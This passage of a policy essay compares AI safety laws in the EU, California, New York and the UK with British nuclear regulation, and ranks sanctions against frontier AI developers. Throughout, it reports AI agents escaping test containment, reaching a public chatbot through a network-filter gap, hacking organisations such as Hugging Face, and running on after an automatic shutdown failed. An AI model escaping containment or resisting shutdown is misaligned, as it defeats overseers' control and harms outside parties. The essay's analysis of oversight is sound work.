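- It makes a false or misleading statement of the kind the Act forbids.
- It fails to report a critical safety incident.
- It fails to follow its own framework.

The state's Attorney General enforces these penalties. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million. Legislators also added an exception for statements a company made reasonably and in good faith.

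In the example, the developer that skipped its hacking test would have broken the law even if the model turned out to be harmless. The Attorney General would only have to prove that the company promised the test and did not run it. Two of the charges against Sellafield Ltd were as simple to prove.

The Attorney General would first have to find out about the missing test. The Act protects employees who report problems, but an amendment removed contractors from this protection, according to a California Legislature analysis. Developers must also send summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are confidential, but they give the state some information about models that the company does not sell.

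SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a model. The Attorney General might seek an injunction under more general California law, but would have to persuade a court that one was available. The state also does not approve frameworks before companies adopt them.

### New York's RAISE Act

No one can enforce New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

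New York differs mainly in that it is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme and make rules. The office will charge large developers for the cost of oversight, much as ONR charges its dutyholders. It can also fine a developer $1,000 for each day the developer fails to file a required statement about its ownership and contacts, or to correct a false one.

The state's Attorney General can sue for more serious breaches. The grounds for suing closely match California's and include failing to follow the framework. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act.

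The penalties do not include withdrawing a model or halting its development. The office's power to make rules could matter more in the long run, because the office might use it to make the duties more specific. It would still need legal authority to order a developer to stop.

### The United Kingdom

Britain appears to have no statute that requires a safety case from AI model developers. A company does not need a licence to train a powerful model there or permission to release one.

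The AI Security Institute, a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the nearest thing to a specialist regulator. It publishes research, advises the government and tests advanced models, often before release, with the developers' agreement. It cannot issue fines or compel a developer to provide access, correct a fault or delay a release. If its staff found that a model could break into other organisations' computers, they could tell the developer and ministers, but the developer would decide what to do.

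General law still applies. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public, as well as their workers, from risks their business creates, so far as is reasonably practicable. In principle, an HSE inspector who thought an AI experiment in Britain carried a risk of serious personal injury could prohibit it. This use of the power is untested, and the inspector would need specialist help to judge the risk.

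Safety-case law can also apply to AI through the companies that use it. An operator that wanted a model to control safety equipment at a reactor would have to justify this in its own safety case. If the developer could not supply the evidence, the operator might be unable to use the model, but the developer could still sell it to other customers.

### The AI laws compared with the British measures

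| British nuclear and offshore measure | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | UK law on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Technical discussions with the AI Office | **Gap:** no set procedure | **Gap:** no set procedure, though the new office could advise | Voluntary advice from the AI Security Institute |
| Order to improve | Requested measures, with a fine for ignoring them | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** |
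| Order to stop | Restriction, withdrawal or recall from the market, and urgent interim measures | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap**, apart from the untested use of a prohibition notice |
| Refusal of permission | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** |
| Closer supervision | More information requests and evaluations of the model | **Gap**, though the state receives risk summaries and incident reports | Partial: an office to receive reports, but no graded supervision | Voluntary testing only |
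| Prosecution or fine | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | **Gap** |

No AI regulator in the table can refuse permission. A company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, but it does not have to wait for an answer. The Commission can keep a model off the market only by acting itself and giving reasons. An AI company can therefore release its model while the regulator is still asking questions, whereas the Hunterston reactors stayed shut while their regulator asked questions.

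### Which failures each law reaches

The table applies each law to the three failures in the hacking-test example:

| Failure | EU AI Act | California and New York | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes no framework | Partly: it must show the Commission that it manages systemic risk, but the Act itself does not require it to publish a framework | Yes | No |
| It does not follow its framework | Partly: the departure must also breach the Act or a binding commitment | Yes | No |
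| It follows a framework that is inadequate | Yes, if it has not properly assessed or mitigated a systemic risk | Mostly no | No |

The American laws are strongest when a company breaks its own promises, because that is the easiest failure to prove, but they let the company decide how demanding those promises are. A developer can face a penalty if it promises a difficult test and fails to run it on one model, yet it would comply by promising an easy test and always running it. This gives companies a reason to promise less. The UK offshore regulator can refuse to accept a safety case if its commitments are too weak.

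The entry for California and New York is "mostly no" because California penalises a company for failing to publish a "compliant" document, and a framework that covers every required subject badly would probably still comply. The law requires the company to describe its approach but sets no minimum level of safety. A framework that leaves out a required subject would probably not comply.

The EU can look beyond whether a company followed its own framework, because Article 55 requires the company to assess and mitigate the risk. The Commission could therefore act against the developer that used the easy hacking test, even if that developer kept every promise in its framework. The Commission would have to show that the assessment was inadequate, and this is the kind of dispute between experts that makes a weak nuclear safety case hard to prosecute.

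Some New York legislators want to close this gap. Senator Gounardes's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would require the new office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028. Another Senate bill would make large developers hire an outside verifier every year to report whether they had followed their frameworks and where the frameworks needed more clarity or detail. With minimum standards, the state could penalise a developer for running a test that was too easy, as well as for running none, but officials would first have to decide how difficult a hacking test should be.

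## Which sanctions would affect a frontier AI developer

Adding the sanctions missing from the AI laws would be worthwhile only if they changed how developers behave. OpenAI is a good test case because journalists have reported a lot about its finances and it stopped some of its own training twice in 2026. At the end of November, its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to a Fortune article that draws on The Wall Street Journal (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*).

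### Fines in minutes of revenue

At that rate OpenAI takes in about $137 million a day, or $95,000 a minute. The table converts several penalties into the time the company needs to earn them, assuming $1.35 to the pound:

| Penalty | Amount | Time OpenAI needs to earn it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sellafield Ltd's fine in 2024 | £332,500 (about $450,000) | Under 5 minutes |
| California's SB 53, maximum per violation | $1 million | About 10 minutes |
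| New York's RAISE Act, maximum for a later violation | $3 million | About half an hour |
| EU AI Act, maximum of 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | About 11 days |

The $50 billion figure is uncertain. Forlini explains that annualised revenue is an informal measure, which usually scales up the revenue of a month, a quarter or even a single day to a full year. OpenAI would not say how it calculates its own. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected earlier figures by that amount.

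The comparison with eleven days holds despite these doubts, because 3% of a year is always about eleven days. Halting all sales for that long would cost any company about as much revenue as a fine of 3% of its yearly income. But the EU calculates its maximum fine from turnover in the previous financial year, whereas a halt would cut current revenue, which is much higher for a fast-growing company. If OpenAI's turnover in that year were half of today's rate, the maximum fine would be $750 million, or five and a half days of current sales.

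Revenue may also be the wrong measure for a company that loses money. The Court of Appeal compared Sellafield Ltd's landfill fine with a week's profit, but OpenAI has no profit. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. A $1.5 billion fine would equal about twelve days of that spending and a little over 1% of that balance. The fine would be a bigger problem for fundraising, because OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion round and the fine would take 7.5% of it.

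Even a fine of this size deters a developer only if it is likely enough to be imposed. A one in ten chance of a $1.5 billion fine has an expected cost of $150 million, so a developer would still save money by skipping a $300 million safeguard. With a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, the state would have to prove 300 violations for the fines to match the cost of the safeguard.

#### California's lawsuit

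California is already testing how much small penalties can add up to. On 16 November 2026, it sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws over agents (models that act on their own) that had escaped from testing. OpenAI earns $2,500 in less than two seconds, but EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the state wants that amount for each violation it proves under the unfair competition law.

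The size of the penalty depends largely on what the court counts as a violation. The state alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If each of 80 occasions were one violation, the penalty would be $200,000. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out about 17,600 actions. If each action were a violation, the penalty would be about $44 million, which is less than eight hours of OpenAI's revenue.

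The rest of the claim could matter more. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also asks for court orders against the company, and EconoTimes reports that the state wants restoration or disgorgement, which can mean giving up gains from unlawful conduct. SB 53 contains no power to stop a model, so an injunction under these older laws may be the state's best way to stop one. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

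### Orders to stop sales or hold back a release

An order to stop all sales would cost OpenAI $137 million a day in revenue, less whatever it saved on computing. The company would still have to pay its staff and most of its other bills. It might also permanently lose customers to Google, which is taking market share, and Anthropic, which is strong among businesses. Unlike a fine, a sales ban would cost the company more every day until it satisfied the regulator.

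A regulator would seldom want to go this far. Businesses that have built ChatGPT into their work would lose it overnight, perhaps because of a fault in one model. OpenAI's managers could guess that the regulator would hesitate, so the threat of such an order would do little to deter them. A threat to keep one new model off the market while older ones stay on sale would be more credible.

OpenAI's recent results suggest what keeping a model off the market might cost. Its annualised revenue is about 20% below what the company expected, which implies a target of around $62.5 billion and a shortfall of about $1 billion a month. The Wall Street Journal's sources partly blame the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. If withholding a successful model caused a similar shortfall, the loss would pass $1.5 billion in about six weeks. This estimate is rough because other things also held revenue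 back and a delayed model can still sell well later.

OpenAI has accepted such delays voluntarily. It held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

Anyone can check whether a product is on sale, so a company would find it hard to defy this kind of order openly. But it might try to sell the same model under another name or inside a different product. An inspector would then need internal records to find out which model customers were using.

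An order to withdraw a model fails if the public can already download its weights. The developer could remove its own copy, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running the model or train it further. An inspector who stops an oil platform does not face this problem. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the regulator's last good opportunity to act is before publication.

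### Orders to stop training

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence of what a training halt involves. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause, which followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

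OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that customers will not pay for this. The extra computing on the riskiest work is a large recurring expense, and OpenAI took it on without a regulator's order.

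#### The September pause

A second incident led to a broader halt. On 20 September, an agent in training was doing a search task on a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the network filtering and contacted a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." OpenAI ended that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. EconoTimes dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

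At Hunterston, where cracking had also exceeded what the safety case allowed, EDF had to persuade ONR before it could restart Reactor 3, which stood idle for 29 months. OpenAI resumed after eleven days without needing any regulator's agreement. A network filter is much easier to repair than a graphite core, so the shorter pause does not show that OpenAI was careless. But ONR's questions exposed a serious gap in EDF's first argument, and no regulator could make OpenAI answer such questions before it restarted.

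OpenAI lost little or no revenue from the eleven-day pause in training. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, a Beijing newspaper, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and the API kept running normally. The company did lose research time and the work it had put into the abandoned run, which it decided to replace with a new one. Time is valuable to a company in a close race, but the published accounts don't estimate how much this loss was worth.

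#### How quickly a developer can stop

The September incident also revealed a fault in OpenAI's emergency controls. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

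In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the safeguards the company now uses. EconoTimes reports that a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job. If Control Room fails, the output of the most capable research models stops too. This is a sensible design because those models can't keep producing output while the system for stopping them is broken.

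A developer therefore could not easily argue that obeying an order to stop is technically impossible. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the instruction, and in September the problem was what happened after the alert. The system also depends on the company being willing to stop, because the same employees would operate the switch if a regulator ordered a halt against the company's wishes.

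Checking that a developer has stopped training is harder than checking that it has stopped selling. An inspector can measure a data centre's electricity use, but cannot tell from it whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The inspector would need records of which jobs ran on which chips, and some assurance that the records were complete. The order would also have to define which models it covered, or a company might continue by training a slightly smaller one.

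### Orders to stop internal use

A developer can use a finished model internally for months without releasing it. Its employees might give the model access to company systems and the internet and have it write software or run experiments. An order against releasing the model would not stop this use.

How much a ban on internal use would set back a developer depends on how much the model speeds up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have little basis for estimating the setback. If models now do much of the work of building their successors, a ban could slow a company more than a fine would.

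Outsiders can see little evidence of how a developer uses its models internally. OpenAI says it monitors all internal uses that involve tools, so records should exist, but a regulator would need a right to inspect them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California and EU law, covers released models. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get round human oversight. A regulator that relied on this document alone might not learn about other dangerous internal uses.

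A complete ban could also make things worse. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. When it moved its research to safer computing environments in August, OpenAI gave priority to safety work. An order that stopped every use of a model would also stop the tests that might reveal what was wrong with it, much as a ban on moving waste at Sellafield would leave the waste in a bad store. A better order would ban ordinary work but let a small team continue testing the model under strict isolation.

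### When the work moves abroad

A nuclear site cannot be moved abroad, but a company can train a model wherever it can find enough chips and electricity, and can copy the finished weights to another country as a computer file. An order to stop training in Britain might therefore only move the training run to a data centre elsewhere. An order to stop internal use might also only move the model, because employees in one country can use a model that runs in another.

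Orders about sales are harder to escape this way, because OpenAI needs access to the European market to sell a model there, wherever it trains the model. Such an order is stronger the more the company earns in the market it might lose. A developer might leave a small country instead of complying, and much of the harm would then fall on that country's own citizens.

The developer's home government has more options, since it has authority over the company and its managers as well as the computers on its territory. California has this authority over OpenAI. A California court could in principle order OpenAI's managers to stop a training run in another state or country, though the company might contest the order's reach.

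### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of these orders would need someone who can see what happens inside the company. Two developers have begun to allow this voluntarily. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help criminals or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices.

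OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangements cover the scope of each assessment, disputes, conflicts of interest and a period before publication in which OpenAI can deal with sensitive findings.

This resembles ONR's enhanced regulatory attention, which also has no legal force of its own. But ONR can serve a notice if closer supervision reveals a breach, while METR can only publish a critical report or leave. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the October announcement that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with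 some of them.

The redactions in METR's November report support part of this criticism, because readers who cannot see most of the best evidence have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. Anthropic had a legitimate reason for wanting to remove confidential information, which was that it could help other developers. METR did at least have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, and it did so.

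Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Six people who can use internal tools are likely to notice things that no outside regulator would, and could confirm whether a company had paused a training run. The law could make them much more useful by giving them a right to stay and a duty to report breaches to a regulator, which would see the unredacted evidence. ONR already reads nuclear security plans that the public cannot see.

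### Directors, publicity and contracts

#### Personal liability

A prison sentence or a ban on running companies does not become less serious as a company's revenue grows. That makes personal liability an attractive sanction when a company can earn enough to cover a $1 million penalty in ten minutes. At present the EU can fine only the company, and Britain has no AI safety offence for which a director could be liable alongside the company.

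If a rule like Britain's on consent, connivance and neglect applied to AI, OpenAI's procedures might make it easier to enforce than it was at Sellafield. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends the safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decision. A leader who rejected a written recommendation to delay a release would find it hard to deny knowing about the danger.

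Employees might respond by putting fewer warnings in writing, and leaders might stop asking difficult questions to protect themselves. The offence would have to cover neglect as well as knowledge, so that leaders could not escape liability by choosing not to find out about a danger.

#### Publicity and investors

Publicity could in theory cost a developer more than any fine. Anthropic raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). A 1% fall in that valuation would cost shareholders $15 billion, ten times the largest EU fine calculated earlier. OpenAI plans to sell shares in 2027, so it already has reason to care about its reputation with investors.

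There is little sign so far that safety failures have this effect. Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their initial price in early December, after it had admitted that its models hacked three organisations during testing. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing after months of alarming news about its agents, but the reports attribute this to the new model's quality and to customers not spending more.

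The companies may worry more about their own staff, as the employers in Johnson's study of press releases seemed to. AI developers compete for a fairly small number of skilled researchers. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". A public finding that a company had ignored its safety staff might persuade some employees to leave.

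#### Exclusion from government contracts

A government can also refuse to buy from a developer it considers unsafe. This needs no new regulator, and other customers may follow the government's example. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how easily a government could misuse this power.

Anthropic asked for assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that courts have disagreed about whether the government's designations were lawful. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court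 upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one.

The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A safety regulator would want a developer to have this ability, since a system like OpenAI's Control Room is useless without it. A company that expects to lose contracts for keeping control of its models has a reason to give up some of that control.

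An exclusion rule would be safer if it applied only after an independent body had found a specific breach of safety law and ended when the company corrected the fault. Even then, a government that depends heavily on one developer's models would be reluctant to use it.

### Applying ONR's table to the September incident

ONR's Enforcement Management Model gives a rough idea of how a British inspector might have handled OpenAI's escaped agent. The agent only reached a chatbot, but an inspector might grade the potential consequence as serious because the attack on Hugging Face had shown that an escape could do much more damage. The controls were weakened because the shutdown failed, although monitoring worked. In the model, this combination counts as a substantial risk.

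The response then depends on the standard that OpenAI fell short of:

| Grade of standard | Possible standard for AI training | ONR's baseline for a substantial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Defined | A law that bans live internet access during training | Notice, direction or licence power |
| Established | A regulator's published principles for containing models | Enforcement letter |
| Interpretive | Practices that developers widely share | Enforcement letter |

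Most standards for frontier AI are still interpretive. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists practices that recur in companies' policies, such as halting development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. These shared practices are close to ONR's example of an interpretive standard. METR also notes that each company's policy is different.

The inspector would therefore have started with a letter that OpenAI could ignore without committing an offence. OpenAI's actual response was much stronger, as it halted nearly all work on its best models. Even if the controls had been absent, the table would have led the inspector to a notice or direction, without prompting them to consider prosecution.

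Publishing official principles would make little difference under ONR's table, which treats established and interpretive standards almost alike. Under HSE's stricter table, publishing them would change the response from a letter to an improvement notice. A regulator that wanted binding orders to be its normal response to AI failures would need some specific rules or a stricter table.

Rules of this kind are possible for simple matters such as internet access during training. They are much harder to write for the central question of whether a model will behave safely, because nobody has a test that settles it.

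### Proposals and objections

Some published proposals would bring AI closer to the nuclear system of permissions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before it continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing risk management before the final training run to limit the burden. Under both proposals, the safety work would happen while a regulator could still refuse permission.

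#### The science is too young

OpenAI admits that AI safety cases cannot yet match the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop unexpected behaviour as they become more capable. It calls the safety case an "aspirational north star". The existence of a report on unsolved questions, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), also suggests that AI developers cannot yet reach that standard. METR and Anthropic researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence they shared.

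This is a strong objection to prosecuting a developer for a weak safety argument, since the developer could call experts to defend the argument. The objection is weaker against withholding permission, where the developer has to supply the evidence and uncertainty is a reason to wait. But a regulator could then withhold permission indefinitely, because a developer may have no way to prove what the regulator asks.

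ONR dealt with a milder version of this problem at Hunterston by letting Reactor 4 run for only about four months before EDF needed a new safety case. An AI regulator could similarly approve a limited amount of training or a release to a few customers, and check the results before allowing more. This would work only if the early stages were safe enough, which is less certain for a model that might escape during testing.

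#### Rivals would gain

A developer that stops while others continue loses ground, although its competitors may soon have to stop too. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September, after its own models had escaped from tests, Anthropic had suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, 北京商报 reported.

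*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a plan in which all developers would have to show that their safeguards work before exceeding agreed capability levels. Each company could then stop without wondering whether its rivals would do the same. The plan leaves open where the first level should be and how a company would pass the check.

A national law could solve this problem among companies in one country, but it would not bind developers elsewhere. A government that fears a foreign rival will hesitate to stop its own companies, and those companies will cite the rival to argue against being stopped. The fear is reasonable if the foreign developer is close behind and would not stop. It matters less when a regulator restricts sales, because the regulator can apply the same conditions to foreign and domestic models in its own market.

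#### Companies would hide their problems

Heavier penalties could make developers less willing to look for failures or report them. If SB 53's maximum penalty applied to each of 80 escapes, a company that reported them all would owe $80 million, so it might choose not to count them. California already accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with published material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI disputes the lawsuit generally and says it has published technical and independent reports.

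A penalty for every escape that a developer finds in its own test runs would punish it for searching. This danger is greatest where only the developer can discover what happened. According to 北京商报, Anthropic found three escapes by reviewing more than 141,000 past test runs, and two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

The law can reduce this problem by punishing concealment more harshly than the failure itself. A developer that reports an escape promptly and fixes the cause might receive only a letter, while one that conceals it would face a large fine and perhaps the prosecution of its managers. ONR similarly welcomes a rise in incident reports but considers prosecuting people who supply false information. The threat works only if concealment is sometimes discovered, which is another reason to have evaluators inside the company.

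### A ranking

The following ranking puts first the sanctions most likely to change what a rich and fast-growing developer does, allowing for how readily a regulator could use them:

| Rank | Sanction | Main source of pressure | What it needs in order to work |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Withholding permission for the next stage of training or for release | The company loses time until it justifies the next step | A licensing law and enough specialists |
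| 2 | Keeping a model off the market | Lost sales, which grow every day | Action before the weights are public |
| 3 | Stopping training or internal use | Lost research time | A legal power and access to internal records |
| 4 | A fine based on turnover | Up to 3% of a year's revenue in the EU | Proof of a breach and a real chance of detection |
| 5 | Personal liability | Leaders risk their freedom or careers | A new offence and a record of who decided |
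| 6 | Publicity | Investors and staff may leave | Reliable findings that people can read |
| 7 | Exclusion from contracts | Lost government business | Protection against political misuse |
| 8 | Fixed penalties of about $1 million | Minutes of revenue | Many separate violations |

Embedded evaluators are not in the table because they put little direct pressure on a company. They do make the other measures easier to enforce, especially a halt to training or internal use.

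This ranking is a judgement, and personal liability is the hardest sanction to rank. It might rank second if courts regularly convicted executives, but British experience gives little reason to expect that. Withholding permission ranks first, even though no AI regulator can yet do it, because Hunterston showed that it makes a company improve its safety argument without anyone having to prove an offence. It also works while the company still controls the model's weights.

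A regulator would not always apply these sanctions in order. If a model were attacking other organisations' computers, the inspector should order the company to stop the attack immediately and examine the safety case afterwards. If a developer had lied about a test, delaying its next model would be a poor substitute for punishing the lie, particularly if that model turned out to be safe.
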